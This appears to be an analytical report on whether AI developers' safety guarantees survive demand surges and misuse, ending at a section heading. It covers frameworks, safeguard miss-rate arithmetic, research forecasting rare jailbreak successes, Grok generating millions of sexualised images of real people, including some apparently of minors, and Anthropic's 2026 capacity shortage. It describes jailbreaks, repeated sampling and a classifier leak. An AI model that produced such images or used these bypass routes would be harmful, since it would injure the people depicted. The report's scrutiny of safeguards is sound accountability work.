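# Whether AI developers' stated safety guarantees hold under unanticipated demand or misuse

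## What developers promise and how scale and misuse strain it

The companies that build large AI models publish safety statements describing what their systems will refuse to do, how they block misuse, and under what conditions they will hold a model back. A *stated guarantee* is any such statement that a developer invites users, governments or the public to rely on, whether or not the developer calls it a guarantee. Developers depend on *safeguards* to make these guarantees true. Safeguards are all the measures that stop or limit harmful use, including refusals learned in training, account bans, limits on who gets access, and *classifiers*, which are smaller automated systems that flag or block requests or answers they rate as harmful.

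Developers write these statements and test the safeguards behind them before they know how people will use the model. A test set usually contains hundreds or thousands of requests, while the public may send billions a day. Usage can grow faster than the developer planned for (a *surge*), and people find uses that the developer had not listed.

### The voluntary commitments and what followed

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items, most of them about process. The companies agreed to *red-team* their models, which means having people inside and outside the firm try to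 make them misbehave. They also agreed to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and publish reports on what new models can and cannot do. None of the eight items sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

Sixteen companies went further in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Under the Seoul text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

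A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A few companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, dates the first to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025. Most rely on *capability thresholds*, defined levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment called these if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company delays the model until they are.

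All twelve frameworks that METR reviewed describe safeguards for deployed models and provide for their own revision. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) have since scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the second *International AI Safety Report*, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

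### Five kinds of guarantee

The most familiar kind of promise is a list of rules for users. In its *Usage policies* (2025), OpenAI forbade threats, non-consensual intimate content and weapons development, among other things, and reserved the right to withhold access from people who break the rules. These rules cover how customers should behave, but not what the system will do if they don't. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute recommends that developers reword such rules as requirements for their safeguards. For example, "Users are not allowed to use the model for malicious cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to do so", which is a much stronger promise and can be tested.

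Developers also make claims about how well their safeguards work. In 2025 xAI claimed that its models answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% under a *jailbreak*, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, reported these figures and described how four developers stopped arguing that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities and began arguing that safeguards contained those abilities. Once a company makes that argument, its case for safety depends heavily on figures like xAI's.

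Promises tied to capability thresholds take effect only when a model becomes dangerous enough. In its Preparedness Framework, which METR excerpts, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For biology, "High" means that the model gives a novice meaningful help (*uplift*) in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. "Sufficiently" is harder to define, and OpenAI itself judges when the condition is met.

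Promises about process commit a developer to an action, such as testing a model or publishing a report, but not to a result, so a company can keep them and still release an unsafe model. Outsiders can often check whether such promises were kept with little expertise. At the Bletchley summit of November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to government testers before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

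Finally, developers promise to respond once misuse has happened, whether with a ban, a patch or a referral to the police. Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, included "maximum jailbreak response times" among the protections for more dangerous models. *Our commitment to community safety* describes how OpenAI detects possible violence and acts on violations. This kind of promise is perhaps the most realistic of the five, because a developer who makes it concedes that some misuse will get through.

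### What makes a guarantee testable

The AI Security Institute proposes five steps for a developer evaluating its safeguards: state the requirement, describe the safeguards, document the evidence that they suffice, plan regular reassessment, and judge whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. The same steps show what an outsider needs to know before saying that a guarantee has held or failed.

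The first thing to establish about a safety promise is its scope, meaning the models, harms and users it covers. The White House commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it judges the remaining protections adequate. The AI Lab Watch post reported that xAI's model did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, which appears to contradict xAI's 1% figure. The post conceded that xAI might have meant the safeguards to be narrow but effective, and nobody can tell which reading is right because xAI did not state the figure's scope.

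The AI Security Institute asks developers to state their assumptions, including the kinds of attacker they have in mind. In the Seoul text, the companies undertook to consider how well their protections reduce risks from "foreseeable use and misuse". The commitment is limited to foreseeable risks, so a developer can honour it without having any plan for a use it failed to foresee.

The evidence might come from red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks, and the institute wants third parties to gather or assess it. This evidence is often limited. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely evaluate a model both with and without its safeguards. Without both results, a low rate of harmful answers can mean either that the safeguards are strong or that the model doesn't know much. GovAI, in *Towards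 a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, adds that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It also asks developers to report *false positives*, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or flags, since a company could otherwise claim a perfect record by blocking everything.

A testable guarantee must also specify the response to a failure, with a deadline if possible, and who may change the guarantee. Developers have kept considerable freedom to change theirs, and have made their promises depend partly on what competitors do. In the frameworks quoted in the AI Lab Watch post, OpenAI and Anthropic each reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protections. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement and safeguards that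 stay stricter than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

### The arithmetic of scale

Even a guarantee with all these parts in place meets a simple numerical problem. The harm that gets past a safeguard is a product:

missed harmful requests = traffic × harmful share × miss rate

In a hypothetical example, a service receives a billion requests a day, 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, and its safeguards block 99% of the harmful ones. The service then receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, and 100 of them get through.

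| Invented scenario | Requests a day | Harmful share | Miss rate | Harmful requests that pass each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Ten times the traffic | 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Ten times the traffic and ten times the harmful share | 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

The safeguard is as effective in the last row as in the first, but the number of harmful answers has grown a hundredfold. A developer who promised to "block 99% of harmful requests" has still kept that promise, while one who promised to keep harmful answers below some fixed number has broken it without changing anything. The last row is plausible because a surge may result from people discovering a harmful use and telling one another about it.

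Safeguards that wrongly flag harmless requests can also overload the review process. If the safeguards in the starting scenario flag 0.1% of harmless requests, they produce about a million false flags a day alongside 9,900 correct ones, so roughly 99 of every 100 flags are false. If people or slower automated systems must review the flags, they need capacity for about 1.01 million a day. With capacity for 1.05 million, they keep up. But if traffic rises by 10%, about 1.11 million flags arrive each day, the queue grows by about 61,000 a day, and after a month it holds 1.8 million cases. The company can add reviewers, or it can raise the score at which the classifier flags a request, which shortens the queue but lets more harmful requests through.

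People who want a harmful answer can also ask repeatedly. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, at least one of *k* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If a safeguard fails on 1% of requests, a moderately patient attacker who tries a hundred times therefore has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions, with no jailbreak, to five small open models that had all received safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they drew 10,000 random answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking also changed, since Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B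 tied on the most likely answer but differed by ten percentage points after 10,000 draws.

Those numbers may overstate how often a commercial service would give harmful answers. The researchers used an automated judge to identify harmful answers, and an error rate of one in several thousand would account for some of the answers it flagged. They also tested models without the classifiers that a commercial service may add, and a service may ban an account long before its ten-thousandth try.

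The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which may not hold. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every harmful question works one time in a hundred, so repeating any of them is likely to succeed eventually. It could also mean that one question in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case repeating a question doesn't help but trying many different ones is very effective. To predict what happens at scale, a developer has to know how the success rate varies across questions.

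### Forecasting deployment failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step forecasting method based on that spread. The team, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to use a test that had not yet produced any failures to estimate failures among a very large number of requests.

1. For each test query, estimate its *elicitation probability* *p*, the chance that a random answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that a model refuses every time in a small test may still have a *p* of one in ten thousand.
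2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, and fit a straight line through the ten points: log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converting it back gives the elicitation probability to expect from the worst of *n* queries.

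The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century. For many distributions, the largest values approach one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel shape, log *S* is approximately linear far in the tail. Jones and colleagues assumed that shape and then checked whether the forecasts came true.

As a hypothetical example of the extrapolation, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the one-in-1,000 query has 1%. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies log *p* by the same factor, here two thirds. The line therefore predicts that the worst query would succeed about 4.6% of the time in a deployment of 10,000 queries and about 13% of the time in one of 100,000, compared with 1% in the test.

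For the main experiment, the researchers chose nineteen dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each, designed to draw out instructions. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

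The forecasts were useful but far from exact, missing by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about fifty), compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. Since 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average error. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%. The direction of the errors matters more for safety than their size, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

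Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* queries succeeds when the model answers each once. The formula is the one for repeated tries, with a separate probability for each query: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This chance was high in some cases where no single query worked reliably, so a red team that looks for one reliable jailbreak can miss the risk.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation, whereas a real attacker would accept any useful answer. In a smaller check with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time when the worst query would succeed in more than half of its tries. The researchers also named two limits. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while going from a thousand test queries to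 a billion requests is a million-fold increase. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

The second limit is the more serious one for unanticipated misuse, and later work supports this. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, to predict how likely each of eleven models was to open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. They note that if one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply when it should refuse, a test set of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no way of fitting the forecast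 line will help. They propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a grid world with traps.

The forecast depends on estimates of each query's risk, which Angell and colleagues obtain with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a question can shift its risk by several orders of magnitude. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared estimators on small models and concluded that the best choice depends on the deployment. Methods that tend to overestimate risk can perform better when the penalties for over- and underestimates are unequal. Developers can make a defensible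 estimate of how often known kinds of misuse will succeed at somewhat larger scale, but nobody has a comparable method for kinds of misuse that are absent from the test.

### Four ways a guarantee can fail

A guarantee fails most visibly when the safeguard breaks. Someone finds a jailbreak, or just asks often enough, and the system does what the developer said it would not do. This raises the miss rate in the formula above. A *universal* jailbreak, which works for a whole class of harmful requests, does the most damage because it raises the miss rate for everyone who learns of it. Red-teamers look for this kind of failure, and a patch can often fix it.

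A safeguard can run out of capacity even if it works as well as before. The classifier needs computing power to score each request and reviewers need time to check each flag, and a surge uses up both. When a check can no longer run, the system may *fail open*, letting requests through unchecked and breaking the promise to the public, or *fail closed*, refusing requests and cutting off paying customers who have done nothing wrong. Capacity shortages are hard for outsiders to detect because companies seldom publish the length of their review queues.

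Harm can also come from a use outside the guarantee's scope, even when every safeguard works as the developer described. METR's table of the risks covered by each framework shows that most of the twelve frameworks concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or speed up AI research. Only Cohere's lists child sexual exploitation. A company's rules for users may well cover the same harm, so a developer can breach those rules while complying with its framework.

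Developers can also change their promises, and sometimes a careful company should. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) promised to revise the rules as the company learned about "unanticipated risks from our users", and its *Usage policy update* (2025) attributed a new revision to growing capabilities and changing use. Anthropic and OpenAI have also rewritten their safety frameworks. The signatories at Seoul accepted that their approaches might evolve, provided they explained the changes publicly. The timing of a change can reveal more than the explanation. Anthropic's standard for protecting model weights excludes attacks by insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The AI Lab Watch post reports that Anthropic added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, and presumes that the company could not have met the old one.

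## Grok's image editor and the surge of sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social media platform X, where anyone could ask Grok's public account to answer a question or alter a picture. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave its users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Many users asked Grok to put women and children in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. This use, which xAI's safety documents barely covered, became hugely popular within days.

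### What xAI and X had published beforehand

xAI's (2025) acceptable use policy, in effect from January 2025, forbade users to depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", to violate a person's privacy or to sexualise children. It had no clause on undressing people or editing photographs of them. A stranger's photo edited to show her in a bikini is arguably not pornographic, so the policy covered the most typical request only if xAI read "pornographic" or "privacy" broadly. The rule on children was much less open to interpretation. On 2 January, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) described images of minors in minimal clothing as an apparent violation of that rule.

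These rules applied to users, and the penalty for breaking them was action against the user's account. xAI made no promise in the policy about which images Grok would refuse to generate.

X's separate *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021) prohibited posting or sharing explicit pictures of people without their consent, including pictures that put someone's face on another person's nude body. None of its examples closely matched an edit that stops short of nudity. The penalty also fit poorly, because X said it would immediately and permanently suspend the account that first posted such an image, and here that account was Grok's own.

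xAI's safety framework dealt with much larger disasters. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) concentrated on misuse that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and on loss of control over AI systems. Its classifiers screened for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. The only numerical limit it set on misuse, an answer rate below 1 in 20, applied to restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

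But xAI also made a broader promise in the framework. It acknowledged that it could not foresee everything the public might do with a model, and said that Grok's visibility on X partly made up for this because it could monitor use there, "observing and rapidly responding to the presentation of risks" of the kind the framework contemplated. On 30 December, the day after the editing feature appeared, xAI (2025) replaced the framework with a new document that kept this promise almost word for word and did not mention intimate images. xAI could argue that sexualised photographs are not the kind of risk it had in mind, but it had told the public that it was watching Grok's use on X and would act quickly.

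### From launch to block

Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted. It found more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 posted in the nine days before. On 6 January X's head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images.

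Plain requests worked without a jailbreak. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) gives "remove her clothes" and "put her in underwear" as examples. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, collected 1,625 image requests from a single hour on 7 January. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that 72% of them concerned pictures of women, and 98% of those were sexualised. Requests about men more often aimed to humiliate them. CIR searched by keyword, so these percentages do not represent all requests to Grok, but the requests it collected do show how openly people asked.

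X made its first large change on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), when it limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, sixteen days after the launch and two weeks after Musk's post, it announced that it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

### How many images, and of what

The most widely quoted figure, three million sexualised images in eleven days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X since 29 December, and used an AI tool to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. CCDH judged 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children.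 Scaling these counts up to all 4.6 million images gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appear to show children.

Sampling error in the overall total is very small, about 30,000 images either way. It matters more for the estimate of images showing children, because each of those 101 images represents about 231 in the full set. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. If CCDH had also misjudged the age of a third of the people in those images, the estimate would fall to about 15,600.

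The definition behind CCDH's estimate matters more than the sampling. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. That would include a picture a woman requested of herself in a new swimsuit, or one of an invented person in swimwear. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell which pictures began as a real person's photograph or whether that person had agreed. The summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, which the page labels as AI-generated, calls all three million non-consensual, but CCDH's figure does not support that. The figure also leaves out images people made privately on Grok's own website and app.

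The New York Times reached a lower figure, 1.8 million, using a different method. Its reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand.

| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, posted 1–7 January |
| Total they were scaled to | 4.6 million, from 29 December | 4.4 million, 31 December to 8 January |
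| People counted | Women, men and children | Women |
| Share judged sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimate | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million |

The different dates explain little of the gap, because 65% of 4.4 million would be nearly 2.9 million. Most of the gap seems to come from who was in the pictures. The Independent reports that almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women, which is close to the Times's figure. This agreement is useful because CCDH is a campaigning organisation that Musk has sued, and the Times used its own method.

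A third count is of the same order of magnitude. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh followed the Grok account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with 200,000 from the Times's estimate. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

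These counts leave little doubt that Grok produced sexualised images on an enormous scale, but it is much less certain how many of those images broke the law or xAI's own rules.

### Which of the changes worked

The best evidence on the countermeasures comes from AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that measured Grok's output before and after them. Its initial report describes a sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January.

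The fall in the share of revealing pictures is hard to attribute to any single measure. The share had already fallen when X announced its block on 14 January. The subscription requirement was in force by then and, according to the Times, had greatly reduced the number of images. But it doesn't readily explain the fall in the share, because a paywall does not obviously change what the remaining users ask for. Subscribers may have wanted different things, or the public outcry may have put people off. It seems more likely that xAI had begun filtering requests before it announced the block, and AI Forensics also interpreted the fall as a sign of new safeguards.

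After X introduced the paywall, CIR found that anyone could still make such images on Grok's own website without logging in or proving their age. A CIR staff member uploaded their own childhood photograph, and Grok edited it to show the child in a bikini. Engadget objected that charging for the feature "merely turned it into a premium feature". CIR saw one advantage in charging, since paying customers are easier to trace and ban than anonymous ones, but it noted that some services accept cryptocurrency.

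The block on X also covered subscribers, and it changed what Grok produced. In the week after it took effect, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which suggests the filter was fairly narrow. CIR argued that even a narrow filter would have stopped much of the abuse from the start, because more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording. Its keyword search probably exaggerated that repetition. A crude filter at launch would still have been better than none, although users adapt. On 9 January, CIR's analysts needed only fifteen minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children.

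On 14 January X also announced a geoblock, a restriction based on the user's location. In the statement quoted by Kapoor, the company promised to stop all users from *generating* images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The ban on *editing* photographs had no geographical limit. The protection against generated images therefore depends on local law and on X knowing where a user is. CIR found an account that appeared to be in the United States but had connected through X's Russian Android app, possibly with software that disguises a user's location. AI Forensics' before-and-after figures cover X as a whole, so the geoblock's effect cannot be isolated from them.

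The most serious gap was outside X. AI Forensics, working with Wired, found that Grok's website and app produced far more explicit pictures than Grok's account on X did, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images of people it suspected were minors, and it reported the images to the French authorities. The Times confirmed on 22 January that X's restrictions did not extend to the app or website. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has since said that the company restricted the standalone service after Ofcom intervened, blocking pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Those restrictions may have come after the Times's report or worked poorly. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it that the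 subjects had not consented.

Engadget reports that 29% of the Grok images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still view it.

### xAI's account and the rewritten rules

The company first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from early January in which X's safety team warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as other offenders. This was consistent with the acceptable use policy, which bound users and not the model. Ten days later the company described "technological measures" that changed what Grok would do, in effect accepting that warnings had not been enough.

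Musk claimed to have seen "literally zero" nude images of minors, The Quint reports. His claim does not directly contradict CCDH's estimate, because CCDH also counted children in swimwear and underwear. It does not address the complaint either, because xAI's policy banned sexualising children whether or not they were nude. When the block came in, X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither Musk nor X explained in these statements why the feature launched without a filter for such requests, and X and xAI did not respond to the Times's requests for comment.

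The written rules changed after the product did. xAI's policy effective from August 2026, which now calls the company SpaceXSI (2026), expressly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering anyone's likeness to show them in a sexual context. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026), also dated August, now covers creating and manipulating images as well as sharing them. It includes sexually suggestive AI edits, and a user can violate it with a prompt even if the prompt fails.

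X's new policy is broader but weaker in one respect. In 2021 X wrote that it "will immediately and permanently suspend" the account that first posted non-consensual intimate media, and in 2026 that it "may suspend" that account.

xAI's safety framework changed least where the surge had exposed it. The version that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June has four main risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI leaves itself room to assess other risks and lists public comments on X among the ways it may learn of an incident. Intimate images are still not among the named risks, so a repeat of the January surge might again fall outside the framework.

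### The investigations

Some governments acted before X had installed its block. Indonesia cut off access to Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Conger and colleagues also report that authorities in countries including Britain, India and the United States began looking into possible violations of local law. On 14 January, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into whether xAI had broken state law. Grok was still in Apple's and Google's app stores when Engadget reported on the matter later that month, despite store rules that prohibit such apps and an open letter from 28 advocacy groups.

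Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, a deadline that X met, according to RTTNews. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Because the Act has gaps in how it covers chatbots, Ofcom could investigate how X handled the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its platform, but not how the standalone Grok service created them. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reported in February that the investigation did not include xAI.

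Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would determine, from the evidence it had gathered, whether X had complied with its duties on illegal content and users' complaints. It had dropped the part of the case about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault that let some accounts without age checks see it. Although Ofcom had no power to investigate standalone Grok over the creation of illegal images, it had informally persuaded the company to block pornographic image generation there for users with British internet addresses, and to stop its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

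The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to identify and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that these duties should have helped prevent the surge, and that the investigation is a critical test of how the Act works in practice. The Commission had not decided the case as of early December 2026.

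The one fine X has received under the Act, €120 million, is unrelated to Grok. The Commission imposed it in late 2025 because it considered X's blue checkmarks deceptive. Musk's company is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the week of Vergnolle's article, eleven months after the surge. She asks whether Europe needs more rules of this kind or needs to enforce the ones it already had.

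## Anthropic's 2026 capacity shortage and the computing cost of safeguards

xAI had no filter against undressing requests when demand for its image editor took off. Anthropic already had safeguards running when its own surge came in early 2026, but it was short of the computing capacity they need. A company in that position could save some by checking fewer requests, and outsiders might never find out.

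### The size of the shortfall

At a developer conference in May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth a year. "And yet we saw 80x," he said, giving this as the reason for Anthropic's "difficulties with compute", VentureBeat reported.

The 80-fold figure for growth in revenue and usage in the first quarter is an annualised rate. It equals about threefold growth over the quarter (the fourth root of 80 is 2.99), while the planned tenfold annual growth equals about 1.8-fold. If usage grew at the 80-fold annual rate, demand at the end of March was roughly 1.7 times what Anthropic had prepared for. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, gives annualised revenue of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $30 billion by April, which is consistent with threefold quarterly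 growth.

To get more capacity, Anthropic rented computing power from Elon Musk's company, a direct competitor. Fortune (2026) called the arrangement an "unlikely partnership".

### What customers lost

On 2 March, Claude's website, apps and coding tool stopped working for two to three hours for most users. Anthropic blamed "unprecedented demand", according to International Business Times' *Is Claude Still Down?* (2026). The API, which businesses use to build Claude into other software, mostly kept working. But The Decoder reports that the API was available only 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which means almost 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud providers typically maintain 99.99%, which would mean 13 minutes of downtime over the same period.

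In late March, Anthropic also rationed access by making subscribers use up their five-hour session allowances faster during peak weekday hours. Weekly limits did not change. Anthropic estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before, according to a notice quoted in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*.

The quality of Claude Code, the coding tool, fell as well. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes:

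- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the tool appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, so that they would resume faster. A bug kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
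- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, and it did not attribute these changes to the capacity shortage. All three should have saved computing if they worked as intended, so the shortage may have made them more attractive. Some users were unconvinced by the explanation, and Fortune (2026) quoted one who accused the company of having "gaslit" its customers.

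Later disruptions are harder to connect to demand. After an outage on 24 August, Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API* noted that Anthropic had not said whether high traffic was the cause. outages.live's *Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a December notice about slow performance and delays in applying purchased credits.

### Whether any safeguard weakened

These notices and explanations describe losses in speed, quality and access. None of them mentions a safeguard, and they contain no evidence that Anthropic switched off a classifier, raised its threshold or checked fewer requests.

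That is weak reassurance, because a failing safeguard produces few complaints. Programmers noticed the decline in Claude Code because it spoiled their work, whereas someone who receives a harmful answer that a classifier should have blocked has no reason to report it. Even with many users complaining, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the forgetfulness bug, which had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), about earlier infrastructure bugs, likewise says that the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

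Infrastructure faults can also defeat a safeguard that is working properly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by a team at Anthropic in which one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but a deployment error let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the flag. The team found the error because it was paying people to attack the system.

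Refusals learned in training are part of a model's behaviour, so giving the model less time to reason or a new instruction could also change what it refuses. Anthropic's explanation of the Claude Code problems reports no safety tests of the three changes, so it doesn't show whether they affected refusals.

To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know what share of requests each classifier scored, when Anthropic changed its thresholds, how long any classifier was unavailable, and what happened to requests in the meantime. A status page wouldn't show this, because a service with its classifiers switched off would still appear to be working normally.

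### Why a classifier uses so much computing

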